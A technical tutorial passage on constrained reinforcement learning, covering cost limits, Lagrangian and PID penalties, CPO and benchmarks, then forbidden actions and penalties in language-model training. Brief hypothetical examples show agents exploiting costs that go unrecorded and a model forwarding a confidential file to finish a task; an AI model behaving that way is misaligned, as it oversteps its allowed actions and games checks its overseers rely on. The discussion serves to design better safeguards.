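With a fixed penalty, the designer must choose its weight before training. If the environment returns violations separately from the reward, the designer can set a limit on them and the learning algorithm can find the weight. OpenAI's announcement of *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and trips pay well enough, the car may drive recklessly despite the fines. With a limit, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

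### Two places for the cost

Safety Gym kept the standard step function and put costs in the `info` dictionary. In its tasks, a robot moves to goals, presses buttons or pushes a box in a cluttered area whose layout changes every episode. The clutter includes hazardous patches of floor, fragile vases and moving objects called gremlins. Each kind of violation has its own entry in `info`, such as `cost_hazards`, and an entry called `cost` combines them. Ray and colleagues left the cost limit out of the environment because they consider it the designer's choice.

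For the delivery robot, a wrapper in this style needs one extra line:

```python
class CostInInfo(gym.Wrapper):
    def step(self, action):
        obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info = self.env.step(action)
        info["cost"] = float(info.get("violation", False))
        return obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info
```

An ordinary algorithm runs on this environment without an error, but it never reads `info["cost"]`, so the robot learns the direct route through the forbidden area. When Gymnasium runs several environments in same-step reset mode, it moves the info dictionary from an episode's last step into `info["final_info"]`. Even a program written for costs then misses every violation that ended an episode if it reads only `info["cost"]`.

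Safety-Gymnasium, which Ji and colleagues released in 2023 as a successor to Safety Gym, makes the cost a sixth return value. Its documentation places the cost between the reward and the end flags. This wrapper converts the previous environment to that form:

```python
class CostAsValue(gym.Wrapper):
    def step(self, action):
        obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info = self.env.step(action)
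        cost = info.get("cost", 0.0)
        return obs, reward, cost, terminated, truncated, info
```

Most ordinary programs unpack five values, so they stop with an error on the first step. Gymnasium's own wrappers, such as `TimeLimit`, fail the same way if the designer puts them around this one. The error is useful because it prevents anyone from ignoring the cost by accident.

A program that picks out the values by position may keep running, but with worse results. It reads the third value as `terminated`, but that value is now the cost. Python treats a cost of 1 as true, so the program ends the episode at each violation. It also reads a real termination as a truncation. To use an ordinary algorithm with Safety-Gymnasium, the designer has to move the cost back into `info`, where the algorithm will ignore it again.

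### Adjusting the penalty during training

The most common way to train against a limit is the Lagrangian method. It subtracts a penalty λ for each unit of cost and adjusts λ, the Lagrange multiplier, as training proceeds. If J_R is the policy's average return, J_C its average total cost and d the limit, the method looks for a policy that maximises

J_R − λ(J_C − d)

while λ moves in the direction that makes this quantity smaller. In practice, the program repeats three steps:

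1. It runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and calculates the average total cost, J_C.
2. It changes λ to max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a step size.
3. It trains the policy for a while with an ordinary algorithm, using r − λc in place of the reward.

Many programs estimate future reward and future cost with separate value functions and combine them only when they update the policy. Otherwise every change in λ would make the old estimates wrong.

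Belouadah and colleagues started λ at 0.001 for most of the methods they tested, with a step size of 0.035 and a limit of 25 per episode. Suppose a robot's average cost is 60 in the first batch, 40 in the second and 20 in the third. With those settings, the formula gives:

| Batch | Average cost | Excess over 25 | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 35 | +1.225 | 1.226 |
| 2 | 40 | 15 | +0.525 | 1.751 |
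| 3 | 20 | −5 | −0.175 | 1.576 |

After the third batch the robot is within the limit, but the penalty per violation is higher than it was after the first batch, when the robot was far over. λ is a running total of past excesses, so it peaks just as the cost reaches the limit. The high penalty then pushes the cost below the limit, and the robot gives up reward it could have kept. λ gradually falls until the penalty is too weak, the cost rises past the limit, and the cycle repeats.

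Even if the delivery robot learned instantly, it would switch between the narrow aisle and the permitted route each time λ crossed 250, as in Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' method. When training stopped, the designer would be left with one of the two routes. With a limit of 0.01 violations per trip and η = 600, λ would change by 6 at each update.

A step size of 60 would shrink the swings from 6 to 0.6. But a robot that started in the aisle with λ at zero would need 417 updates instead of 42 to leave it, and it would exceed the limit throughout.

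### Damping the oscillation

Stooke and colleagues, whose method appeared earlier for its handling of reward scales, borrowed a remedy from control engineering. A PID controller, the kind that keeps a car at a set speed, combines three responses to an error: one proportional to its current size, one to its accumulated total (the integral) and one to its rate of change (the derivative). The ordinary multiplier update uses only the accumulated total. The PID version calculates

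λ = max(0, K_P(J_C − d) + I + K_D × rise)

where I is the running total from the ordinary update, and the rise is the increase in cost since the last batch, or zero if the cost fell. The designer chooses K_P and K_D.

With K_P = 0.05 and the same three batches, the multiplier behaves quite differently:

| Average cost | Ordinary λ | λ with the proportional term |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.226 | 2.976 |
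| 40 | 1.751 | 2.501 |
| 20 | 1.576 | 1.326 |

The proportional term makes the penalty strong immediately and lets it fall while the cost is still above the limit. In real training, the different penalties would also change the costs. The derivative term acts when the cost rises. If the cost went from 20 back up to 24, a K_D of 0.05 would add 0.2 to λ before the robot exceeded the limit.

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on eight simulated tasks. The PID version exceeded the limit by less during training on every task where either version exceeded it. Belouadah and colleagues' results are more mixed. Their PID version got back under the limit faster than the ordinary one on seven of nine tasks, but on a task where a simple robot drives to goals, its return was 6.4, compared with 21.8 for the ordinary version. The extra terms add settings, and the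 usual values evidently don't suit every task.

### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues introduced constrained policy optimisation (CPO) in the 2017 paper with the fixed-penalty ant. At each update, CPO looks for the policy with the highest predicted return among those that keep the predicted cost within the limit and stay close to the current policy, as measured by how much their action probabilities differ. The policies that are close enough form the *trust region*. Within it, CPO approximates the changes in reward and cost by straight lines, which makes the problem small enough to solve at every update. The solution implies a penalty weight, which CPO calculates afresh each time instead of keeping a running multiplier, so the weight doesn't lag behind the cost.

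Suppose the limit is 25, the current policy's average cost is 27, and the largest step within the trust region could lower the cost by 3. CPO takes the step that most improves the return among those in the region that lower the cost by at least 2. If the average cost is 40 instead, no step within the region reaches the limit, so CPO makes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and lowers the cost as much as it can.

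Recovery steps can prevent an agent from ever learning the task. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) gives an example with two states and a cost limit of zero. From the first state the agent can move to the second, where one action is safe and earns a reward and the other may cause a violation. The best policy always moves to the second state and takes the safe action. But as long as the agent sometimes takes the unsafe action, moving there more often raises the cost. The paper shows that CPO therefore never increases the probability of that move. An agent that starts by moving there 10% of the time can never earn more than a tenth of the best return.

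### The 2019 benchmark

Ray and colleagues tested the Lagrangian method and CPO on the 18 Safety Gym environments that have constraints. They combined the Lagrangian method with PPO and with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an older algorithm that also limits how far each update moves the policy. They set the limit at 25 violations per 1,000-step episode. They trained the two simpler robots for 10 million steps and the four-legged one, Doggo, for 100 million, with three random seeds each.

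The table gives the averages at the end of training, normalised so that ordinary PPO scores 100%. "Violation" counts only the cost above 25. "Cost rate" is the average cost per step over all of training.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24.0% | 2.6% | 24.5% |
| TRPO | 109.4% | 113.2% | 100.4% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33.1% | 1.8% | 26.5% |
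| CPO | 78.4% | 59.3% | 64.6% |

The Lagrangian versions removed about 97% of the excess cost and kept between a quarter and a third of the return. CPO kept far more of the return but still exceeded the limit, with 59% of PPO's excess cost. This failure contradicted Achiam and colleagues' original results. Ray and colleagues attribute it to approximation errors on harder tasks. They also left out the learned predictor of future violations used in the original experiments, which may account for some of the difference.

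The averages don't show that PPO-Lagrangian failed completely on Doggo. Its normalised return there was 0%, although ordinary PPO taught the robot to walk and reach goals. On the simplest robot, TRPO-Lagrangian kept 56% of PPO's return. The constraint was manageable for a robot that could move easily, but it prevented learning on Doggo, which also had to discover how to walk.

These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Ray and colleagues tuned the settings by hand and warned against treating the results as each method's best. CPO has since done better in experiments by Belouadah and colleagues, where it averaged a cost of 26.9 on a goal task and 19.6 on a four-legged walking task, against the same limit of 25.

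### Current methods with a positive limit

CRAX, which appeared in June 2026, simulates its environments on graphics processors, so Tomilin and colleagues could run much longer tests. They trained seven constrained methods and ordinary PPO on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, for 500 million steps each and usually with ten seeds. The cost limit was again 25, and they called a method safe in an environment if its final average cost was below that. The last column shows in how many of the 24 environments each method had the highest return among the safe methods.

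| Method | How it treats costs | Safe, easiest level | Safe, hardest level | Safe overall | Best safe return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores them | 25% | 0% | 12% | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts them from the reward | 88% | 25% | 50% | 1 |
| PPOLag | Adjusts a multiplier | 88% | 100% | 96% | 2 |
| PPOPID | Adjusts a multiplier with PID control | 100% | 88% | 79% | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining budget to the state | 38% | 12% | 25% | 1 |
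| P3O | Raises a penalty while the cost is too high | 62% | 75% | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Limits the cost within each policy update | 75% | 88% | 83% | 6 |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and lowering cost | 75% | 38% | 58% | 3 |

The plain Lagrangian method was the safest but seldom had the highest return. P3O most often had the highest return among the methods that stayed within the limit, but it broke the limit in more than a quarter of environments. PPOCost applies a fixed penalty of 1 per unit of cost, which was nearly always enough at the easiest level but usually too small at the hardest. PPOSauté uses the budget method from the previous section. It performed poorly, which shows that the theoretical guarantee for large penalties doesn't carry over reliably to neural networks.

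The ranking by return changes easily. In the block-pushing task, changing one ordinary PPO setting raised the returns of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O from 25–34 to about 81, putting them ahead of FOCOPS. Safety depended much less on such settings. Tomilin and colleagues also found that the typical uncertainty in a final score was 40% of its average with three seeds and 22% with five. Small differences in the 2019 table, which used three seeds, are therefore unreliable.

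A designer can also change the limit. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPOLag with limits of 15, 25 and 35, and it adapted to each. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it.

Belouadah and colleagues' algorithm, CSPO (June 2026), is a further attempt to deal with the lagging multiplier. While the policy is over the limit, CSPO adds a temporary amount to λ:

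α × excess / (‖∇g‖² + ε)

Here ∇g measures how strongly the cost responds to small changes in the network's parameters, α is a setting between 0 and 1, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With an excess of 10 and α at 0.3, the addition is 0.75 if ∇g has length 2 but only 0.03 if it has length 10, because a small step then already changes the cost a lot and a large addition would overshoot. The addition disappears once the policy is within the limit, so CSPO has the same solutions as the original constrained problem.

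They tested CSPO on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a limit of 25, five seeds and 10 million steps. These are some of the results, with the average cost in brackets:

| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PID version | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, reach goals | 23.8 (23.7) | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) | 22.6 (26.9) |
| Car, press buttons | 0.70 (23.4) | 0.52 (25.8) | −1.36 (32.7) | 0.85 (33.3) |
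| Ant, speed limit | 3,232 (24.5) | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,190 (25.3) | 3,056 (19.6) |
| Hopper, speed limit | 1,692 (7.1) | 607 (22.6) | 1,579 (21.4) | 1,639 (28.1) |

CSPO's clearest advantage is that its costs stayed under 25 on all nine tasks. Its lead in return is often small, and it doesn't lead on every task. On HalfCheetah it reached 2,008, while FOCOPS reached 2,871 and also stayed within the limit. Some of the tasks remain hard, as the return of 0.70 on the car's button task is close to zero.

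### When the limit is zero

A limit of 25 makes sense for wear on a motor but not for collisions with people. If the designer sets the limit to zero, the Lagrangian method can no longer lower λ, because the average cost can't be below zero and so J_C − d is never negative. Wagner and colleagues point out that the result then depends heavily on the starting value of λ. If λ starts too low, the agent stays unsafe for a long time, and if it ends up too high, it can't come back down.

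Their own method, SB-TRPO (December 2025), calculates the largest reduction in cost available within the trust region and requires each update to achieve only a fixed share of it, 75% in their main experiments. The update can use the remaining freedom to improve the return. This avoids the trap in the two-state example, because the agent can learn to choose the safe action in the second state without also having to avoid that state. For small, fully known problems, Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version converges to the lowest possible cost and to the best return available at that cost.

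They compared it with ten other methods on seven difficult Safety-Gymnasium tasks, setting every limit to zero. They trained for 20 million steps with five seeds. Each table cell gives the share of episodes without a violation, followed by the average return, counting the return as zero for episodes with a violation.

| Method | Simple robot, goals | Car, goals | Hopper, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
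| SB-TRPO | 68%, 1.6 | 66%, 1.4 | 100%, 860 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47%, 1.3 | 45%, 1.2 | 58%, 510 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79%, 0.09 | 75%, 0.23 | 60%, 72 |
| CPO | 86%, −1.3 | 82%, −0.73 | 100%, 880 |

SB-TRPO offered the best compromise on the two goal tasks, where CPO was safer but accomplished nothing. On Hopper, CPO did as well as SB-TRPO. Even after training with a limit of zero, SB-TRPO broke the constraint in about a third of episodes on both goal tasks. No method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, and Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when the agent is in use. One such safeguard is a shield, if the designer has a reliable model.

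### Averages, and violations along the way

Methods that train against a cost limit usually violate the constraint during training, because the starting policy has no information about the hazards and the multiplier rises only after violations. Ray and colleagues note that standard algorithms without a memory of past experience must keep collecting unsafe experience to learn from it.

A good final result can hide this. On CRAX's task of running below a speed limit, all four methods that Tomilin and colleagues examined finished within the limit. Three of them had exceeded it during training, and P3O's average overshoot across the whole run was larger than the budget itself, which was 25. On two navigation tasks, all four methods exceeded the limit noticeably. CSPO shortens periods over the limit more than it prevents them. On the ant task, Belouadah and colleagues counted about 122 violations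 per run for both CSPO and PPO-Lagrangian, but CSPO recovered in about 5 rounds of training each time, compared with 14 for PPO-Lagrangian.

These methods also limit only an average, so an agent can comply and still go far over the limit in some episodes, as the car did in Moghimi and Ávila Pires's driving test. A designer who needs every episode to stay within the limit has to use one of the budget methods from the previous section or block the action.

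### Specifying ordinary behaviour

Constraints can also describe behaviour unrelated to safety. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) studied this for video game characters. A designer may want a character to move in a certain way while it carries out its task.

They first tried the usual approach of choosing penalty weights. A character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. With one requirement, many of the seven runs succeeded. With two, only 2 of 49 combinations produced a character that met both requirements and did the task well. With all three, none of the 343 combinations did. A finer search might have found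 one, but each extra weight would add many training runs.

They instead give each requirement a cost of 1 on every step where a named behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The average cost per step is then the share of time the character spends on that behaviour, so the designer can write "in lava at most 1% of the time" as a limit of 0.01. To require a behaviour instead of forbidding it, the designer swaps the ones and zeros. Because the signal is still a cost, the swap doesn't give the agent a new reason to prolong the episode, whereas turning a penalty into a bonus can.

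A character trained with any one of five such constraints learned to meet it and reach the goal. With all five, the character met the constraints but did not reach the goal, like the idle agents that large penalties produce. Roy and colleagues solved this by adding a constraint that the character must reach the goal in at least 99% of episodes. They also applied that constraint's multiplier to the ordinary reward, which guides the character step by step. The character then broke the other constraints for a while, learned the task, and afterwards learned to meet the other constraints too. This is acceptable in a game, but a physical robot would commit more violations during training.

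### Limits that nobody can meet

The more constraints a designer adds, the more likely it is that no policy can satisfy them all, even if each looks reasonable alone. Suppose the delivery robot may average at most 0.01 violations per trip and must finish at least 90% of its trips within five steps. It can meet the first requirement by taking the permitted route or the second by taking the aisle, but it can't meet both. The permitted route takes eight steps, so the robot would have to use the aisle on at least 90% of its trips, which would average at least 0.018 violations per trip.

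The Lagrangian method gives no clear warning of this. At least one requirement is always unmet, so the multipliers keep growing. Roy and colleagues tested an extreme case by requiring a character never to touch the ground. After 7.5 million steps, they replaced this requirement with one it could meet. By then the multiplier had grown so large that the value estimates diverged and the character's performance collapsed.

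They prevented the collapse by making the weights of the reward and all the constraints add up to 1. Each constraint k has an underlying number z_k, and its multiplier is

λ_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

where a₀ is a constant that represents the main reward. With a single constraint, the weights are equal when z₁ equals a₀. When z₁ is larger by 5, the constraint has 99.3% of the weight, and no further increase can take it above 100%. The character trained this way stayed stable and learned normally once the requirement became possible.

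This keeps training from breaking down, but it doesn't make the requirements compatible. While a constraint is impossible to meet, it takes nearly all the weight and the agent learns little else. A designer who suspects a conflict can train an agent with no task reward, only penalties for exceeding the limits. If the agent still exceeds some limits, the limits may be incompatible, or the learner may have failed to find a policy that meets them. The delivery robot's two requirements do conflict, so the designer has to relax one of them.

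### Errors in the cost function

An objection from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as their users intend, is that separate costs don't solve the hardest part of the problem. Designers often write reward functions that look right but lead to harmful behaviour. A constrained problem also needs at least one cost function, which people can get wrong too, so constraints would only move the problem from one function to another.

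Ray and colleagues reply that the reward and the costs differ in kind, because the reward describes what the agent should do and the costs describe what it must not do. They conjecture that agents will learn safety requirements more easily and follow them more reliably if the designer keeps the two separate. One reason is that prohibitions carry over between tasks. A reward for assembling one product is of little use for specifying how to assemble another, but "do not physically strike a human" applies to both. They add that constraints are compatible with methods that learn a reward function from human judgements, because the same methods can learn a cost function.

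The objection is correct about violations that the cost function fails to record. If the map of the forbidden area leaves out one corner, entering that corner has a cost of zero. When cutting through the corner saves time, training leads the robot there without raising the reported cost. The easier version of Safety Gym's goal task deliberately includes one fragile vase with no cost attached, so a robot can knock it over on every trip and still satisfy the constraint. A fixed penalty or early termination would have the same gap.

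The reply is correct about a different error, choosing the wrong weight. With a fixed penalty, the designer has to identify the violation and also work out how much reward it must outweigh, and the second step has to be repeated whenever the rewards change. A limit of 0.01 violations per trip still means the same thing after such a change, and training adjusts the multiplier to the new rewards. The designer could even reuse the same cost function for a robot that cleans the warehouse instead of delivering parcels.

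Ray and colleagues also make the broader claim that separating costs from rewards makes safety requirements easier to learn and transfer. This is plausible, but their benchmark does not test it, because every cost function was correct by definition and every agent trained on a single task. They proposed testing part of the claim by training an agent under one set of safety requirements, changing the task, and checking whether the agent still meets them.

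## Invalid and forbidden actions when training language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, programs that write text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. A language model's actions are text, so it has many more ways to produce an invalid action than a robot with three commands. It may also have tools that carry out a harmful instruction without raising an error.

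### Episodes made of text

Suppose a company trains a model to work as an office assistant. An episode starts with a request, such as to move Friday's meeting to Monday. The model writes its first turn, which may contain reasoning and a *tool call*, structured text that names a function and its inputs. A program called a parser extracts the call, the environment runs the function, and the model reads the output before writing its next turn. The episode ends when the model gives a final answer or runs out of turns or tokens. The model often gets a reward only at the end, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure.

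*SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes multi-turn tool use as a decision problem with two levels. An action is a whole turn at the upper level and a single token at the lower level. The training program excludes tokens returned by tools from the update because the model didn't choose them.

An action can go wrong in three ways:

| Problem | Example | How the environment can detect it |
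|---|---|---|
| Malformed output | The model leaves out a bracket in a tool call | The parser can't read the call |
| Failed tool call | The model replies to an email that doesn't exist | The function raises an error |
| Forbidden action | The model forwards a confidential file to an outside address | Only through a rule that someone has written |

The model gains nothing from malformed output or failed calls, just as nothing is gained by driving the taxi into a wall. But a forbidden action, like the delivery robot's short cut, succeeds and may help the model finish the task.

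### Returning an error message

Many tool environments respond to a failed call with text and let the episode continue. One example is OpenEnv, an open interface modelled on Gymnasium. According to Hugging Face's *Core API*, OpenEnv's step result contains an observation, an optional reward and a single `done` flag. It has no field for a cost or a disallowed action, and the single flag can't distinguish termination from truncation. Input that doesn't fit the declared action type raises an error in the program.

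When a tool call fails, OpenEnv puts the error in the observation. Hugging Face's *MCP Tools in OpenEnv Environments* lists five types of error: the tool doesn't exist, the inputs are invalid, the function failed while running, the connection failed, or the call timed out. It notes that different types often call for different rewards, since a lost connection isn't the model's fault. There is no separate type for forbidden actions. A designer can make an email function refuse outside addresses by raising an exception, but the refusal has the same type as a crash, so the reward code has to read the error message to tell them apart.

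It also matters where the designer puts the check. OpenEnv lets a deployed agent call tools directly, without going through the step function. These direct calls skip the reward calculation and the rules for ending an episode. A check inside the email function still runs on them, but a check in the step function doesn't.

NVIDIA's library NeMo Gym also returns errors as text so that the model can correct itself. NVIDIA's *Resources Server Implementation* describes an office assistant whose reward depends only on the final result. The checker replays the model's tool calls in a fresh copy of the office, runs a reference solution in another copy, and compares five tables (emails, calendar events, plots, project tasks and customer records). The reward is 1 if all five match and 0 otherwise. The checker skips calls that fail during the replay, so a model that makes four failed calls before the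 correct one still gets the full reward.

This comparison would detect a forwarded file, because the email table would contain an extra message. It wouldn't detect a model reading private records it didn't need, because reading doesn't change any table, so a penalty based on the comparison wouldn't apply to that violation.

The verifiers library lets the designer choose a response for each kind of error. According to its page *ToolEnv*, the environment normally shows the error message to the model, but the designer can list errors that end the episode. This code blocks emails to outside addresses and stops at the first attempt:

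```python
class ForbiddenAction(Exception):
    pass

def send_email(recipient: str, body: str) -> str:
    """Send an email."""
    if not recipient.endswith("@example.com"):
        raise ForbiddenAction("Outside recipients are not allowed")
    return deliver(recipient, body)

env = vf.ToolEnv(
    tools=[send_email],
    dataset=dataset,
    rubric=rubric,
    stop_errors=[ForbiddenAction],
)
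```

If an unfinished task earns 0, this works like early termination for the delivery robot. The model loses only the reward it could still have earned, so the designer needs an extra penalty to deter a model that was going to fail anyway.

### Penalties for malformed and invalid actions

In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) trained models on simulated household tasks and online shopping. The prompt lists the allowed actions, and the model has to write its chosen action inside a pair of tags. As with Taxi's action mask, the list is only information, so the model can still write something else. The reward is 10 for success and 0 for failure, minus 0.1 for each invalid action.

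A household task lasts at most 50 steps, so penalties for invalid actions total at most 5, and a success always scores higher than a failure. This is reasonable for wasted moves, but penalties this small wouldn't deter a forbidden action that turned a certain failure into a success. Deterring that would require a penalty above 10.

Some systems for mathematics penalise a badly formatted answer more than a wrong one. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), the model has to put its final answer in a box. It gets +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and −2 if there is no box. The larger penalty also encourages guessing, because a model that can't solve a problem scores higher with a wrong answer in a box than with no box. *ReSPO* (2026) gives −1 for anything other than a correct boxed answer, so a wrong guess scores the same with or without a box.

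### How the group changes a penalty

The effect of these penalties depends on the training algorithm. Many systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no value function. It samples several answers to the same prompt and calculates an *advantage* for each:

advantage = (return − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes the tokens in an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

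Suppose the model attempts a task eight times, as in Feng and colleagues' experiments, and succeeds every time. An episode with one invalid action returns 9.9 and the others return 10. The table shows the advantages with and without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Episodes with an invalid action | Their advantage | Advantage of the others | Theirs, undivided | Others, undivided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
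| 1 of 8 | −2.65 | +0.38 | −0.0875 | +0.0125 |
| 4 of 8 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −0.0500 | +0.0500 |
| 7 of 8 | −0.38 | +2.65 | −0.0125 | +0.0875 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | None left | 0 | None left |

The penalty for an invalid action is 0.1 in every row, but it has less effect on training as more episodes contain an invalid action. When all eight episodes contain one, they all have a return of 9.9, the advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing from the penalty. A larger penalty doesn't help, because it lowers every return and the group average by the same amount. A model that always makes the same formatting mistake therefore needs another way to learn the right format, such as training on correct examples first.

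In this example, dividing by the standard deviation also removes the effect of the penalty's size. With a penalty of 1 instead of 0.1, the advantage in the first row would still be −2.65. Without the division, it would change from −0.0875 to −0.875. Feng and colleagues tested both versions and found that leaving out the division helped on some harder tasks and made little difference on others.

The result is very different if the episodes also differ in success. Suppose four succeed, four fail, and one of the successes contains an invalid action. That episode has an advantage of +0.985, compared with +1.005 for the other successes. GRPO gives every token in an episode the same advantage, so the update makes the invalid action more likely. The episode's advantage would be negative only if the penalty exceeded 5.7.

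Feng and colleagues' algorithm, GiGPO, reduces this problem by also comparing actions taken from the same state. Suppose one action completes the task immediately for a return of 10. Another action is invalid and leaves the environment unchanged, and the model completes the task on the next step. With their discount factor of 0.95, the invalid action has a return of −0.1 + 9.5 = 9.4, so it ranks below the valid action, mostly because of the delay. With a small model, GiGPO raised success on the household tasks from 72.8% to 86.7%. Both algorithms used the same penalty, so the improvement comes from the extra comparison.

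Another common technique can remove the effect of penalties altogether. *DAPO* (2025) describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that discards groups in which all answers are correct or all are wrong, and samples new ones. When rewards depend only on correctness, the advantages in these groups are zero, so the model learns nothing from them. But the filter checks only correctness, so it would discard every group in the table above, including those in which the penalty had an effect. A designer who uses this filter with penalties should discard only groups whose total rewards are identical.

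### Dropping an episode

Instead of penalising an episode, a training program can leave it out of the update. Xue and colleagues do this when a model that solves mathematics problems with a code interpreter produces a *void turn*, which contains neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. They compared this with two alternatives on a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Response to a void turn | AIME 2024 score | MATH-500 score |
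|---|---|---|
| Continue and keep the episode | 20.8 | 73.1 |
| Stop and keep the episode | 26.1 | 77.3 |
| Drop the episode from the update | 50.5 | 88.4 |

The second row is close to "zero reward and stop", since an episode that ends on a void turn rarely succeeds. Training without the filter was unstable, so Xue and colleagues report each method's highest score during training. Using peak scores favours the unstable methods, so the filter's lead is more convincing.

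The paper gives two reasons for the difference. First, the interpreter's output can differ from the text the model was first trained on, and the model may respond with very improbable tokens. If a token had a probability of 0.0001 when the model wrote it and 0.001 during the update, the ratio between them is 10. The algorithm's usual limit on this ratio doesn't apply when the advantage is negative, so a failed episode can cause a very large update. Second, a failed episode lowers the probability of its good early turns, which discourages the model from using several turns at all. Leaving out improbable tokens or tokens with high ratios helped much less, with AIME scores of 23.3 and 26.3 respectively.

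### Over-long answers

Training programs also drop episodes when an answer reaches the token limit. The reasoning may have been sound, so treating the answer as wrong can mislead the learner. When *DAPO* dropped such answers from the update, the AIME score rose from 30 to 36. Another change raised it to 38, and a graded length penalty then raised it to 41. The penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens and rises linearly to 1 at the limit of 20,480. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens gets a reward of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. *ReSPO* still used a penalty of this kind in September 2026, starting at 4,096 tokens.

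Other results are less favourable. In *VL Norm* (2025), neither dropping over-long answers nor applying a graded penalty helped on an arithmetic puzzle. Dropping them led to the longest answers, and the penalty led to the shortest, which limited exploration. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that dropping over-long answers helped when the limit was about 8,000 tokens but hurt when it was about 32,000. A plausible explanation is that a short limit cuts off many good answers, while answers that reach a long limit are more likely to be rambling.

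*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) found a more serious problem when the algorithm has a value function, as PPO does. If the program also drops unfinished answers from the value function's training, nothing encourages the model to finish. Suppose half of a model's answers finish with an average reward of 0.8, and the other half hit the limit and get 0. A value function trained on all the answers predicts 0.4, so the finished answers are better than predicted by 0.4 on average, and training encourages the model to finish. A value function trained only on the finished answers predicts 0.8, so they are no better than predicted on average.

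Zhou and colleagues prove that dropping the unfinished answers from both updates maximises the average reward *among finished answers*, provided the value function is accurate and each answer is treated as a single action. By that measure, a model that finishes 10% of its answers with an average reward of 0.9 scores higher than one that finishes 90% with an average of 0.6, although their overall averages are 0.09 and 0.54 when unfinished answers count as zero.

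They observed this when training a 9-billion-parameter model on programming problems. The reward among finished answers improved, but the share of unfinished answers approached 100%. Without any filtering, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Dropping unfinished answers only from the policy update worked best of the three approaches, although the reward still fell sharply near step 160. Their full method adds two changes that limit how much noisy returns influence the value function. It stayed stable on all three tasks, with one training run per task.

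The same choice arises in GRPO, where the group's average reward replaces the value function. Suppose a group has three successes with a reward of 1, and one failure and four unfinished answers with a reward of 0. The average over all eight is 0.375, so the finished answers, whose mean reward is 0.75, have a positive advantage on average. Their mean advantage falls to zero if the group average excludes the unfinished answers.

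The proof also shows why dropping episodes is a poor response to a forbidden action. If the program removes every episode with a violation from both updates, training maximises the average reward among the remaining episodes. A model that breaks the rule in 90% of episodes incurs no penalty, provided it does well in the rest. Dropping episodes is more suitable for faults that the model didn't cause, such as a lost connection.

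### Constrained training on human preferences

Many qualities of a good answer, such as politeness, have no simple automatic check. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their judgements, and the language model is trained to get a high score from the reward model. The score only approximates people's judgements, so pushing it too high can make the answers worse.

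In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used constraints to prevent this. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One score measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and another measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. When they trained on either score alone, a separate measure of quality first rose and then fell. They called the turning point the *proxy point*.

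Moskovitz and colleagues' method keeps the model as close as possible to its original version while requiring each score to reach its proxy point, and adjusts a Lagrange multiplier for each score during training. In one version, the proxy point is only a minimum, so once a score reaches it, the multiplier can fall to zero, but the score may keep rising as the model improves on the other score. A second version requires the score to equal the proxy point, so the multiplier also pushes the score back down if it goes too high. The constrained methods improved the quality measure, although this was an average of automatic text statistics and not a human rating. Finding the proxy points took either several complete training runs or a search within a single run.

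These constraints keep each score in the range where it is reliable. Safe RLHF uses them to limit harm. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) describes the model as maximising a helpfulness score while keeping a learned measure of harm below a threshold. This is a CMDP in which both the reward and the cost come from human judgements.

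Chua and colleagues learn the constraints from examples of good and bad behaviour. In one bad example, an assistant gives a wrong answer and insults the user, and in another, a player in a text game drinks poison. Their method learns a reward function and several cost functions from these examples, then trains the model with a separate adjustable multiplier for each cost. It also gives extra weight to the worst outcomes.

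One test of learned constraints used a text-based navigation task with danger zones that moved after training. The agent committed fewer violations after the move when it followed a safe path, and a small language model committed none when the learned constraints were applied to it. This is a proof of concept, and danger zones on a map are much easier to define than rules such as "do not reveal private data". A learned cost function can also miss kinds of violations that the examples don't cover.

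## Checking whether the trained agent respects the constraint

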